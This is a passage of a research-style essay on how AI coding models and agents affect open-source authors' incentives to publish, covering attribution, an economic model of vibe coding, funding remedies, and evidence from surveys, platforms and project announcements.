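| CodeGenLink | Link, if the search finds the page | Link, if similar enough | No credit | No credit |
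| Asking for the licence | Often right for permissive code, rarely for copyleft | Much the same | Not tested | Not tested |
| OLMoTrace | Source documents | Only unchanged stretches | No credit | No credit |
| HybridSourceTracker | Likely sources | Likely sources after renaming | No credit | No credit |
| Permissive data and opt-outs | Fewer copyleft copies, no credit | Fewer copyleft copies, no credit | No credit | No credit |
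| Private training | Fewer copies, no credit | Fewer copies, no credit | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chinese wall | Meant to prevent copies, no credit | Meant to prevent copies, no credit | The intended result, no credit | Passes ideas on without credit |

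## Why credit matters to the decision to publish

Most tools that limit copying don't credit anyone, so authors whose code reaches people through a language model will usually go unnamed. Whether this makes them less willing to publish depends on what they hoped to gain from publishing.

### Why people publish code for free

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) called the behaviour of volunteers who give away their code "initially startling" to economists, and explained much of it by career concerns. People often work hard at unpaid work because it affects what future employers will think of them. Public code suits this purpose because anyone can read it and the commit history shows who wrote it.

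*The Incentive To Participate In Open Source Projects* is a theoretical analysis of how this incentive changes as performance becomes more visible to the people who matter, depends more on effort, or reveals more about talent. Uncredited copying reduces visibility, because an employer who sees Tim Davis's sparse-matrix code in a stranger's program can't tell that Davis wrote it. Coding agents can also make public code a poorer guide to talent. *who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a thread on the forum Tildes, quotes a press article questioning why employers should value a contribution if the contributor only ran a tool on the project. That problem would remain even if models credited every author correctly.

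Employers also seem to reward recognition from a project's community. Hann and colleagues studied contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002. Those who reached a higher rank in the Apache community earned 13% to 27% more, while making more contributions did not in itself raise pay. Colleagues who have seen the work grant this rank, so a missing attribution notice in someone else's program would probably not affect it.

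Many contributors have reasons other than credit. In the survey behind *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), learning ranked first. Fun, sharing knowledge and a belief that source code should be open have stayed important since the earliest surveys. Career prospects matter to many contributors, but fewer than a third take part for pay. Reputation and altruism have moved up the ranking, while solving one's own problem has moved down. Some people contribute because they have used other people's free code and want to give something back.

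Companies and some individuals sell services around a free project, such as support, consulting or a hosted version. Bleasel describes two approaches that have worked for companies. One is to offer a cheaper open version of a tool that people dislike, as Cal.com did with the scheduling service Calendly. The other is to use the free project to attract customers to a paid product, as Next.js does for Vercel's hosting.

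*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) compares the strength of these motives by pooling results from 41 studies of open source and similar projects. Its main analysis covers 9,632 people. The correlation with the amount of work people contributed was 0.24 for enjoyment, 0.25 for money, 0.26 for reputation and 0.28 for identifying with the community. These correlations are modest and nearly equal, so losing any one motive would not stop most people from contributing.

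The correlation between wanting a reputation and contributing was 0.35 on platforms that publicly display a contributor's standing through points, ranks or badges, and zero on platforms that don't. This is the best evidence in the study that credit has to be visible to motivate people, but only three samples came from platforms without such displays. Most of the underlying surveys were taken at a single point in time, so contributing may have raised people's interest in reputation rather than the other way round. GitHub's star counts also stay on a project's page when a model copies its code, though the project could gain fewer new stars if fewer people visit the page.

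### How AI can weaken the motives

AI can reduce the rewards of publishing in at least five ways, and only the first and last in this table are about attribution.

| What changes for the author | Motives it mainly weakens | Would naming the author help? |
|---|---|---|
| Models reproduce the code without credit | Reputation, job prospects | Yes |
| Users reach the package through an agent and never visit the project | Paid services, reputation | Only if people follow the name back to the project |
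| Users no longer need the package | Teaching, reputation | Very little |
| Rivals can copy the product cheaply | Paid services | Very little |
| The author feels that others are using the work unfairly | Reciprocity, enjoyment | In part |

Maintainers can lose direct engagement with users even when attribution stays intact. When an agent installs a package, the licence file normally comes with it, so nobody has broken the licence. But the agent reads the documentation and works around the bugs, and the user may never learn the package's name. The article quoted on Tildes describes experiments with six coding models, where packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the engagement that sustains maintainers.

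*The fate of “small” open source* (Lawson, 2025) describes blob-util, a package that people may no longer need. Lawson wrote this small JavaScript library for handling chunks of binary data about ten years ago, and people still download it more than five million times a week. Claude can now write functions like those in the library on request, and its version of one was close to Lawson's, probably because it had trained on the library.

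Lawson regrets losing a chance to teach, not the missing credit, and says the download numbers don't matter much either. The library came with a playful tutorial meant to help people solve other problems later, and a user who gets the function from a chatbot has no reason to read that tutorial. Lawson argues that developers have less reason to write such a library when people have less reason to use it. A copyright notice above Claude's function would not bring the tutorial's readers back. AI isn't the only cause, though, because browsers and the JavaScript system Node.js were already taking over the work of small libraries.

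Customers of paid software can also build their own. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much spending this replaced. If the same happens with hosted versions of open-source products, it will reduce the income that pays for their development.

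Rivals can use agents in the same way. Bleasel reports that an employee of the database company Neon rebuilt the company's web console in about half a day for around $100, to argue that the console was not what made the company valuable. Bleasel thinks companies selling a cheaper open alternative have the most to fear, because customers could get the same thing from a rebuilt copy. When Cal.com closed its source in April 2026, it cited the threat from AI tools that find security holes, not the threat of copying.

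Some authors object to language models being trained on their code, not only to the lack of credit. Jevgenij Protopopov single-handedly wrote Kefir, a compiler that turns C code into machine instructions, according to the University of Utah's *Kefir C compiler for x86_64* (2025). Protopopov has since ended its public development, calling the step necessary for the project's sustainability, according to Feedbagel's *Kefir C compiler development moves to private mode indefinitely*. Protopopov used to publish code without needing a reason, according to a Hacker News thread that f311a started, but now feels that the main beneficiaries are companies that collect it to train language models, which goes against the intention behind its GPL licence. A credit line in a model's answer would do little about that complaint, since Protopopov objects to who benefits. This is one developer's view, and the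 thread quotes only part of the announcement.

### A model of the decision to share

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these effects in one economic model. Vibe coding here means telling an AI agent what to build and letting it choose and assemble the packages. The result is a theoretical prediction, as Malo and colleagues note.

In the model, a developer pays to build a project before knowing how good it will be. Its quality *q* is at least 1, and the chance that *q* exceeds a level *x* is x^(−γ). If γ is 3, one project in eight is more than twice as good as the minimum. With a lower γ, a larger share of projects is outstanding.

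The developer then decides whether to share the project, which has a fixed cost *c* for packaging, documentation and maintenance. Each user picks one package, and better packages attract more users, in proportion to q^σ. If the substitution parameter σ is 2, a package twice as good as another gets four times as many users. With M shared packages, a package of quality *q* gets this share of all users:

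n(q) = q^σ / (M · Q)

Here Q is the average of q^σ over all shared packages. Each user brings the author a reward *r*, which can be money, reputation or job prospects. The total number of users is set to 1, so the author of a package receives r · n(q) and shares the package if this reward is at least *c*.

The weakest project that anyone shares, with quality q₀, only just covers its cost:

r · q₀^σ / (M · Q) = c

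For this distribution of quality, Q is always the same multiple of q₀^σ, namely K = γ / (γ − σ). Replacing Q with K · q₀^σ removes q₀ from the equation and leaves

M = r / (c · K)

The amount of shared software therefore equals the reward per user divided by the product of the sharing cost and a constant. The constant is the ratio of the average shared package's earnings to the weakest one's.

As an invented example, let γ = 3 and σ = 2, which makes the constant 3. Suppose a million users are each worth $3 to the author whose package they choose, and sharing a project costs $1,000. The weakest shared package earns $1,000 and the average one $3,000, so the total of $3 million supports 1,000 packages. If the reward per user falls by 70%, to 90 cents, the total falls to $900,000 and supports only 300 packages. The number of shared packages also falls by 70%, whatever the value of the constant,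 because the constant is the same before and after.

The cost of building a project does not appear in the formula. If that cost falls, more people start projects, but they compete for the same users, so a project has to be better to be worth sharing. The two effects cancel exactly in this model because of a convenient mathematical property of the distribution that Koren and colleagues chose.

Existing software also makes new software cheaper to write, because developers build on packages that others have shared:

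development cost = W^(1−β) / V^β

If existing software does a third of the work in a new project, and the available packages become 10% less valuable to the people who use them, the project costs about 3.6% more with labour costs unchanged. Fewer people then start projects, the best of the resulting projects are worse, and costs rise again. This feedback helped open source grow quickly, and it can also speed up a decline.

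Koren and colleagues think there was too little open source software even before AI. Its developers receive only a small part of the value they create, and developing it costs about 0.1% of its value to users.

### What happens when users switch to agents

In the model, AI makes packages easier to use, which benefits users and developers. But people who use a package through an agent bring its author no reward, so if 70% of use goes through agents, the reward per user falls by 70%.

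The paper's calibration uses γ = 3 and σ of about 1.5, which makes the constant 2, and β = 1/3. Koren and colleagues set γ at twice σ based on how unevenly GitHub stars are spread among the most popular repositories. Across all repositories, the ratio of γ to σ is close to 1, which would make the constant much larger but would not change the percentage falls in shared packages. The value of σ comes from a study of video games because nobody has measured it for open-source packages. The parameter θ measures how easily people switch between using a package directly and using it through an agent. Koren and colleagues set it at 3 or 4 based on field experiments with coding assistants.

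With these values, θ = 3 and 70% adoption, their formulas give the following changes from a world without AI:

| | Only developers use AI | Users also go through agents |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

Value to users falls less than the number of packages because AI makes the remaining packages more useful. With θ = 4, value falls by 43%, since people who switch easily between packages gain less from having a choice.

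Koren and colleagues call the first column the short run. Developers write more code, but users still visit the projects, so the reward per user stays the same. Developers start more projects, but the number worth sharing doesn't rise, which would fit the growing amount of AI-written code that nobody uses. A rise in the amount of code on GitHub would therefore be consistent with the model, but a rise in the number of packages that authors share and maintain would contradict it unless the reward had risen or the sharing cost had fallen.

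### What the model leaves out

Koren and colleagues combine credit, attention and money into one reward per user, and don't estimate the effect of credit alone. Their result is mostly about lost direct engagement, in a setting where the agent still uses the author's package and the notice may be in place. They don't consider rivals' copies, a sense of unfair use, or the cases in the earlier sections, where a model writes out somebody's function and no package is involved.

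The formula can give a rough idea of what restoring credit would achieve. Suppose an agent naming the author were worth a tenth of what a direct user brings. At 70% adoption, the reward per user would then be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37% of its old level, and shared packages would fall by 63% instead of 70%. The tenth is a guess that could be far too low for an author who mainly wants a reputation and may be too high for one who sells support.

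Many authors publish for enjoyment and may not respond to the reward at all. Their effect on the model's result depends on how much they enjoy sharing. If everyone gets enjoyment worth *e* from sharing, the cost of sharing drops from *c* to *c* − *e*. More packages are shared to begin with, but the number still falls by 70% when the reward does. Only authors whose enjoyment covers the whole cost would keep sharing regardless of how many users they have.

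Fewer authors may keep publishing code for the fun of it than surveys suggest. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that intrinsic motives, which include enjoyment, altruism and belonging to a community, had a correlation of 0.49 with people's intention to keep contributing, but only 0.21 with the work they did. For motives such as money and reputation, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. The difference between the two kinds of motive depends partly on one unusual sample, but it is a reason to be careful with authors who say they will continue for fun. Enjoyment can also depend on users, as it did for Lawson, who liked teaching them.

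The model probably understates how much AI helps people write software. It assumes that AI makes existing packages easier to use but doesn't reduce the labour a project needs from the programmer. In the second column of the table, starting a project costs about 16% more than before AI, because the loss of packages outweighs the gain in productivity. That is hard to believe when Cloudflare could rebuild most of the Next.js interface in a week for about $1,100. If the labour a project needs fell to about a sixth of what it was, users would be as well off as before AI under the model's formulas, though with 70% fewer shared packages.

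Users would also gain overall if agents made packages more than roughly 2.2 times as useful. Koren and colleagues' calibration implies a figure of about 1.5 at 70% adoption. That estimate is based on field experiments with earlier assistants, which raised productivity by 26% to 56%, and agents have improved a great deal since. Koren and colleagues say the long-run outcome depends on whether people switch because agents are much better or only because switching is easy.

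The cost of sharing may change too, though the model holds it fixed. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning from authors at the ACM, a society for computer scientists, that coding tools add review work for maintainers, many of whom lack reliable funding. Koren and colleagues mention the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who said that a fifth of the security reports sent in 2025 were AI-generated junk. But agents can also write documentation and fix bugs, and Bleasel thinks AI is speeding up maintainers' work. With the reward down by 70%, the number of packages would fall by 76% if the sharing cost rose by a quarter, and by 40% if it halved. Koren and colleagues write that a higher sharing cost leads more people to start projects, but their formula implies the opposite.

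Some packages also have less engagement to lose than others. Koren and colleagues point out that some are infrastructure, which many other packages depend on but few people visit. Their authors may never have received much engagement from direct users, so a switch to agents would change little for them.

These objections weaken the paper's forecast that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" under the traditional business model more than they weaken its main idea. If authors depend on users who visit the project, and agents keep those users away, some authors will lose their reason to share. How many lose it depends on their motives, which the model reduces to a single number.

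### How to pay authors whose users come through agents

Koren and colleagues don't want to slow the adoption of AI. They propose three ways of making up for the lost reward.

The first is a "Spotify for open source", in which companies that sell coding agents would share part of their subscription income with maintainers, according to how much their agents use each package. The usage data would cost little to collect because the agents already have it. The main difficulty is getting competing companies to agree. The scheme would pay the author of a package that an agent installs, but it would not pay Lawson when Claude writes its own version of a blob-util function, because there is no record that the library influenced the answer. To pay him, the scheme would need the kind of provenance tool that only works with open training data.

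The payments would have to be large to keep as many people starting projects as before. Koren and colleagues calculate that at 70% adoption the reward per user could fall by only about 11%, so people who use packages through agents would have to bring authors at least 84% of what direct users bring. If agent users brought nothing, 84% of authors' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software.

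Those thresholds keep the number of new projects constant, which is a stricter aim than keeping users equally well off. In the same model, users would be as well off as before with a fall of about 45% in the reward per user, because AI makes the remaining packages more useful. Agent users would then have to bring authors only about 35% of the reward that direct users do. A revenue-sharing scheme could therefore be worthwhile even if it paid authors much less than they have lost.

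The second remedy is direct funding from foundations, companies and governments. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey estimating that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' time. AI companies have begun to contribute in a small way. According to Willison, Anthropic offered maintainers six free months of its $200-a-month Claude plan, worth $1,200. Applicants need a project with at least 5,000 stars or a million monthly npm downloads, and must have worked on it in the previous three months, though Anthropic also invited maintainers of less visible but important projects to apply. blob-util far exceeds the download threshold, but a small, finished library may not have needed any recent changes. The offer is also for access to an AI agent, which is of little interest to somebody who stopped publishing in protest against AI companies.

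The third is to earn money in ways that don't depend on visits, such as licensing to large companies, charging for access to a service, or selling tools to other developers. Agents can bring in customers for these products. Bleasel notes that AI tools create more than 60% of new databases at Supabase, a company that sells hosting for its own open-source database platform. Supabase can charge for a database no matter who sets it up, but the author of a small library usually has nothing similar to sell.

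## Evidence on whether authors are publishing less

Koren and colleagues predict that authors will share far fewer packages as users move to agents. To test whether missing credit plays a part, researchers would ideally study authors who lost their credit but kept their users, income and control over the work. Nobody seems to have found such a group. The available evidence is opinion surveys, activity counts and public announcements, and most of it is about something other than credit.

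### What developers say in surveys

In *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) asked programmers how they would feel if their code were used to train a model without their permission. They e-mailed 30,659 GitHub users who had shown interest in any of 30 AI coding projects, for example by starring or contributing to one. The survey ran for six weeks from January 21, 2024, and received 574 valid responses, from fewer than 2% of those contacted.

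Of the 554 respondents who knew AI coding tools, 41%, the largest group, said they would be neither pleased nor displeased to have their code used for training. In written comments, many respondents were indifferent or even pleased to have their open-source work included, but objected to training on proprietary code. One was happy for a company to train on their MIT-licensed projects, but thought that GitHub training on proprietary code was "a bit different".

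Eight of the 574 respondents wrote that models should respect licence terms, including attribution. Their suggestions ranged from a citation beside each piece of generated code to a single list linking to all the training data. The count includes only people who raised the point in their written comments, so others may have agreed.

The sample probably leans toward people who like AI. About 90% of respondents familiar with the tools used them in their work, and an author angry enough to stop publishing would be unlikely to star a coding assistant's repository. The answers also date from early 2024, before agents could rebuild a whole project in a week.

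The questionnaire covered ownership, compensation, attribution and legal risk, but didn't ask whether people had published less. One respondent worried that unauthorized training would make developers reluctant to contribute to open source, but this was a prediction about other people. Nobody seems to have published a later survey that asks authors about their own decisions.

### Fewer questions and fewer visits

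The best-documented decline in posting is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions with their names and reputation scores shown. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) report that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

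The site had already been losing about 7,000 weekly posts a year, so the researchers needed a comparison. They used four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were a Russian and a Chinese programming forum, in countries where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. The other two were mathematics forums, since ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Their equation, slightly simplified, is

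log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β · T

Here T is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The site effect accounts for lasting differences in size between forums, and the week effect for anything that affects all of them at once, such as holidays. β is the remaining change, which is specific to Stack Overflow. It was an average fall of 15% over the six months, and the gap had reached about 25% by the end. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound because some users of the comparison sites probably had ChatGPT too. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* gives similar figures for questions alone, with an average fall of 14% and a fall of 28% by May 2023.

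This method measures the size of a change but not people's reasons for it. The details of the decline are consistent with people asking ChatGPT instead. Posting fell most for the most widely used programming languages, which made up more of ChatGPT's training data. It also fell among both newcomers and experts, whereas a protest over credit should be strongest among experts, who have a reputation to protect. People who no longer need to ask a question haven't withdrawn any work, and experts have fewer questions to answer when fewer people ask.

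Some researchers also argue that AI text increasingly resembles expert work, so expertise loses perceived value and people become less willing to share it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*. This is similar to a loss of recognition, but it would happen even if chatbots listed their sources for every answer, because the answers would look just as expert.

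The clearest case in software is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Koren and colleagues show that its weekly downloads rose steadily while Stack Overflow questions about it declined. They also quote Tailwind's creator, who reported that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was "down close to 80%".

Tailwind lost direct engagement, though its attribution was probably intact. Fewer visits seem to explain only part of its lost revenue. If visits and revenue fell over the same period, Tailwind now earns about a third as much per visit as before. The visitors who stayed away may have been the ones who used to pay, or AI may now write the kind of ready-made page designs that the company sells. Tailwind is still publicly available and more popular than ever, so the case shows that the rewards for publishing can collapse, but not yet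 that authors then stop.

### Public repositories after ChatGPT

*Generative AI and the division of labor in Knowledge Work* (Lefrere, Poinsignon and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, comes closer to measuring publication itself. It finds fewer active public repositories per developer after ChatGPT's release, with a larger drop among developers linked to firms. Lost credit could explain this, but so could users needing fewer small projects or firms not wanting to give their code to competing AI systems.

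*Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) examines open-source projects run by US public companies before and after the launch of Copilot. Senior developers became more productive at coding, while junior developers created more valuable projects. Ye argues that AI makes code a weaker sign of ability, so juniors with careers to build turn to creative work that shows it better. If so, these juniors responded to the loss of code's reputational value by changing what they worked on rather than withdrawing. Naming the people who wrote the training data would not reverse that loss.

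### Artists and photographers whose work trained AI

Researchers have studied creators' reactions to AI training more closely on image platforms than on code platforms. Lin (2024) studies the art site DeviantArt in *Hiding From Generative AI* and summarizes earlier work on the Chinese platform LOFTER and the free photo site Unsplash. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* covers Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art.

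| Platform | What happened | How creators responded |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | In 2020 it released 25,000 photos for training AI | Photographers in the dataset uploaded 40% fewer new pictures and were more likely to leave |
| DeviantArt | In November 2022 it launched an image generator, with artworks in the training data by default | Digital artists who didn't use AI posted 21% fewer works there |
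| LOFTER | In March 2023 it launched an image generator | Artists posted 40% to 50% fewer works, and did not return to their old level when the platform removed the generator |
| Pixiv | A prominent image generator came out | Illustrators posted significantly less, comic artists were less affected |

The Unsplash study gives the strongest evidence that people publish less because AI developers use their work. The researchers compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with others on the same site whose pictures weren't. The release came about two years before image generators became popular, so competition from generated pictures can't explain the fall in uploads. Professional and popular photographers cut their uploads more than others did. Photographers in the dataset also began uploading pictures more similar to existing ones, so the site received fewer and less varied pictures.

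However, Unsplash's licence doesn't require users to name the photographer. The people who stopped uploading had already agreed to go uncredited, so they must have objected to something else about the release, such as the lack of consent or payment. Esade's summary of the study, *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, says the study won the best paper award at the 2026 DRUID conference on innovation research.

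Lin compared digital artists on DeviantArt with artists there who make jewellery, dolls or woodwork by hand, whom image generators threaten much less. The sample consisted of artists whose work the site had featured. Lin also followed 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram, and found that the digital artists had cut back only on DeviantArt. They were still making and publishing art, but they avoided the platform that had offered it for training. DeviantArt changed its default setting for training after two days, but this didn't help.

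Lin suggests that artists either feared imitation or wanted to express frustration that AI models were taking their ideas. Credit might ease the frustration but would not prevent imitation. On Pixiv, competition and attention seem to matter more. Illustrations lost bookmarks after the generator came out, while comics were harder for it to replace because they need a consistent style from one picture to the next.

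A study summarized by NYU Stern found that creators became less active on a platform that launched an AI tool and more active on one that banned AI. Their main concerns were that AI would replace them, that its work was poor and that it infringed copyright.

The image results may not carry over to code. A generated picture can compete directly with the artist's own, whereas a programmer who publishes a library under the MIT licence has already allowed companies to build on it. The developers whom Stalnaker and colleagues surveyed were less worried about training than the artists on DeviantArt. But the image studies make the worry harder to dismiss, because thousands of people changed what they uploaded.

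### Authors and hosts who gave their reasons

Unlike activity counts, public announcements include a stated motive, though not necessarily the whole of it. The table lists decisions by Cal.com, which sells scheduling software; Codeberg and SourceHut, two small competitors of GitHub; and two projects from earlier sections.

| Who | Decision | Main stated reason | Does it concern credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
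| Cal.com | Closed its source, April 2026 | Security | No |
| Codeberg | Voted to ban "vibe-coded" projects, July 2026 | Hosting costs and damage to collaboration | In part |
| SourceHut | Banned AI-assisted content, August 2026 | Politics and ethics, above all the climate | In part |
| Kefir | Ended public development | Companies benefit from training on the code | Very little |
| Asahi Linux | Moved from MIT to the GPL, November 2026 | People copied and rewrote its code without credit | Yes |

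Pumfleet (2026), Cal.com's chief executive, gives "one simple reason: security" for the company's decision in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. He argues that attackers can now use AI to search public code systematically for weaknesses, and cites a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD kernel that AI uncovered and learned to exploit within hours. FOSS Force's reporter had expected the usual complaint that people take free code without paying for support, and found its absence refreshing.

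A company could still have an unstated commercial motive, such as preventing copying. Cal.com left an open version, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence, but its commercial code had by then diverged significantly from that version, including a rewritten login system, so the current product is no longer available to copy. Neither the stated motive nor a commercial one concerns attribution, since a rival that included Cal.com's notice would be just as much of a threat.

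Codeberg is a German non-profit association that hosts free software. Its members passed two motions in July (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*). One commits Codeberg to not training AI on the code it hosts. The other, which passed by 358 votes to 144 with 14 abstentions, changes the terms of use to prohibit vibe-coded projects. About half of the active members voted.

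Most of the reasons the association gives are practical. Crawlers that collect training data overload the servers by requesting every page, including every old version of unchanged files. A type of drive that cost €700 some years ago now costs €3,700. Some projects with one developer and almost no users use as much computing as the largest community projects. Credit comes up only indirectly, in the part of the post that GEO, a site about cooperatives, reposted. There the association complains of "license laundering", in which a model regenerates copyleft code without the duty to share changes. It also describes a vicious cycle in which collaboration becomes less rewarding, so people generate software for themselves and never maintain it.

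Codeberg's ban on projects that consist mostly of generated code could reduce publication of such code there. It may even encourage authors who want to work among other people, as a ban did on the platform in the NYU Stern summary. The programmer Ronacher criticized the decision partly because it is hard to tell which projects are mostly generated. He could no longer say what percentage of his own recent work he had written himself.

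SourceHut (2026) went further, with new terms that prohibit original content written with the help of a language model, even tickets and e-mails. People can still use AI privately to review their work. In its announcement, SourceHut accuses AI companies of taking open-source software "by force" and disregarding its licences, and cites the chardet rewrite as a troubling incident. But it says its biggest concern is the climate, so it would probably have made the same decision even if every model credited its sources perfectly.

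Other projects have changed hosts. The founder of the web browser Dillo announced a move away from GitHub because of its focus on AI, and the Linux distribution Gentoo set up on Codeberg, citing GitHub's attempts to push Copilot on it, according to Wikiwand. Like the artists who kept posting on Instagram, these developers still publish their work, and anyone who trains a model can still download it.

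The public record does not yet contain a well-documented case of an author who stopped publishing mainly because a model left out their name. Kefir is the clearest case of an author withdrawing, but Protopopov's complaint was about who profits from the code. The clearest complaint about credit came from Asahi Linux, whose developers chose a stricter licence and continued to publish. tldraw's proposal to hide its tests was mostly a joke. The record would miss people who stopped without announcing it and developers who never published a first project.

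Most maintainers don't reject AI on principle. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found 281 policies on AI in contributions across 2,000 popular GitHub repositories and 36 well-known projects and organizations. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI for code and 14.9% forbid it. The policies govern what outsiders may submit, so they are weak evidence of how maintainers feel about models training on their code. They also come only from projects that are still public.

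### Offers to buy private code

AI developers can download public code for free but have to pay for private code. According to 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI*, Google has e-mailed some Android developers an invitation to a "confidential content offer pilot", which would pay them for access to their apps' source code. Android Authority reports that the developers keep full ownership.

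Brokers have also entered the market. Hansel_hud_gtm_guy, who works for the broker HUD, writes in *Would you license your old/dead codebase as AI training data for $10k?* that leading AI laboratories pay up to $10,000 for a suitable codebase. The owner keeps the rights and can license the same code to several buyers. The post is a sales pitch, so the figure is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

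According to the post, the best candidates for sale are abandoned products with several contributors and many commits over months or years. Some founders of failed companies used to put such code on GitHub as a parting gift. Founders now have a reason to keep it private, because publishing it would probably destroy its value as exclusive data. Buyers are also paying for the commit history, which many training pipelines for public code discard.

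Nobody has reported how many developers accept these offers or how many of them would otherwise have published. Any effect on publishing would come from the money, but lost credit and the market for private code could indirectly reinforce each other. An author who turns down $10,000 to publish code for free must value something else about publishing. If that is recognition, poor attribution makes the offer more attractive.

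### Why record totals don't settle the question

GitHub is growing faster than ever, whereas one might expect it to shrink if authors were withdrawing in large numbers. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that developers created more than 121 million repositories in 2025, the most in any year. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that pushes (uploads of new commits) and pull requests (proposals to change a project) from one country to public repositories in another rose by 16% in the first quarter of 2026 over the previous quarter. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced record numbers of commits and pushes in October.

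Much of this growth comes from AI agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 17% of pull requests began as an agent's draft in March and over 40% in September. It counts 110 million such pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply a total of roughly 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September, so the number that agents did not start rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million.

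The second figure also includes requests that a person opened after an assistant had written the code, so the increase may not be good news about human authors. A moderate change in how people use assistants would be enough to produce the whole increase.

The number of projects published each year can rise even as many authors stop publishing. Suppose 100,000 people each publish one handwritten project a year. Then 30,000 of them stop, while 20,000 newcomers each begin publishing five agent-built projects a year. The yearly total rises from 100,000 to 170,000.

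Most new repositories also have no audience. Koren and colleagues report that of about 125 million GitHub repositories, only 10.3 million had ever received a star. If a thousand experienced maintainers stopped publishing, users would notice at once, but it would barely change a count of 121 million new repositories. It's FOSS reports that 81.5% of contributions in 2025 went to private repositories, even though 63% of repositories were public.

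The more convincing evidence of higher output follows particular projects or people. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* combined GitHub's records of Copilot use with public project data and found that Copilot raised code contributions per project by 5.9%. On DeviantArt, about 11% of artists adopted AI, and adopters who were already on the site posted 55% to 60% more than before. AI helps some people publish more, including people who couldn't have finished a project without it.

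An author may publish more because AI has reduced the work involved, but still less than they would with proper attribution. A before-and-after comparison measures only the combined effect, so it can show an increase even if lost credit discourages some publishing.

### A study that could isolate the effect of credit

GitHub is in the best position to separate them, because Copilot already searches for public code that matches its suggestions. The company could pick authors whose code Copilot often reproduces, assign them at random to four groups and follow them for a year:

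| Group | What the author receives | What Copilot's users see beside the matching code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 2 | A monthly count of how often Copilot reproduced the code | Nothing new |
| 3 | The same count, and a note that users saw the author's name | The author's name and the licence |
| 4 | The same as group 3 | The name, the licence and a prominent link to the project |

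The difference between groups 2 and 3 would be the effect of credit. Group 4 would add visits, so its difference from group 3 would show how much of the damage comes from lost direct engagement. Group 1 is there because news of the reuse could itself discourage authors, as the release of the dataset did on Unsplash. All four groups would have the same access to AI tools, so the general growth in AI-written code would affect them equally.

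GitHub would then count how many authors in each group published a new project or release, made a public repository private or changed a licence. The number of authors needed per group is roughly

n = 2 · p(1 − p) · 2.8² / d²

where *p* is the share who would normally publish something in a year, *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and 2.8 is the usual value for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. If half the authors normally publish, detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 9,800 authors per group. One percentage point takes about 39,000. GitHub has more than 180 million users, so either is possible if Copilot reproduces enough different authors' code.

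The experiment would deny some authors credit that GitHub could have given them. GitHub could reduce this objection by crediting everyone by name once the year is over. More seriously, authors would still go uncredited in every other company's models, so the result would probably understate what credit everywhere would achieve. The experiment would also cover only copied text and miss people who had already left.

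Without GitHub's help, researchers could run a cheaper version as a survey. They would describe a finished but unpublished project to each developer, then randomly tell some that AI tools will name them, others that users will visit the project, and others neither. This would separate the effect of credit from the effect of visits, but the project would be imaginary, and Omidmand and Nosratabadi's results show that people's intentions can differ from the work they actually do.
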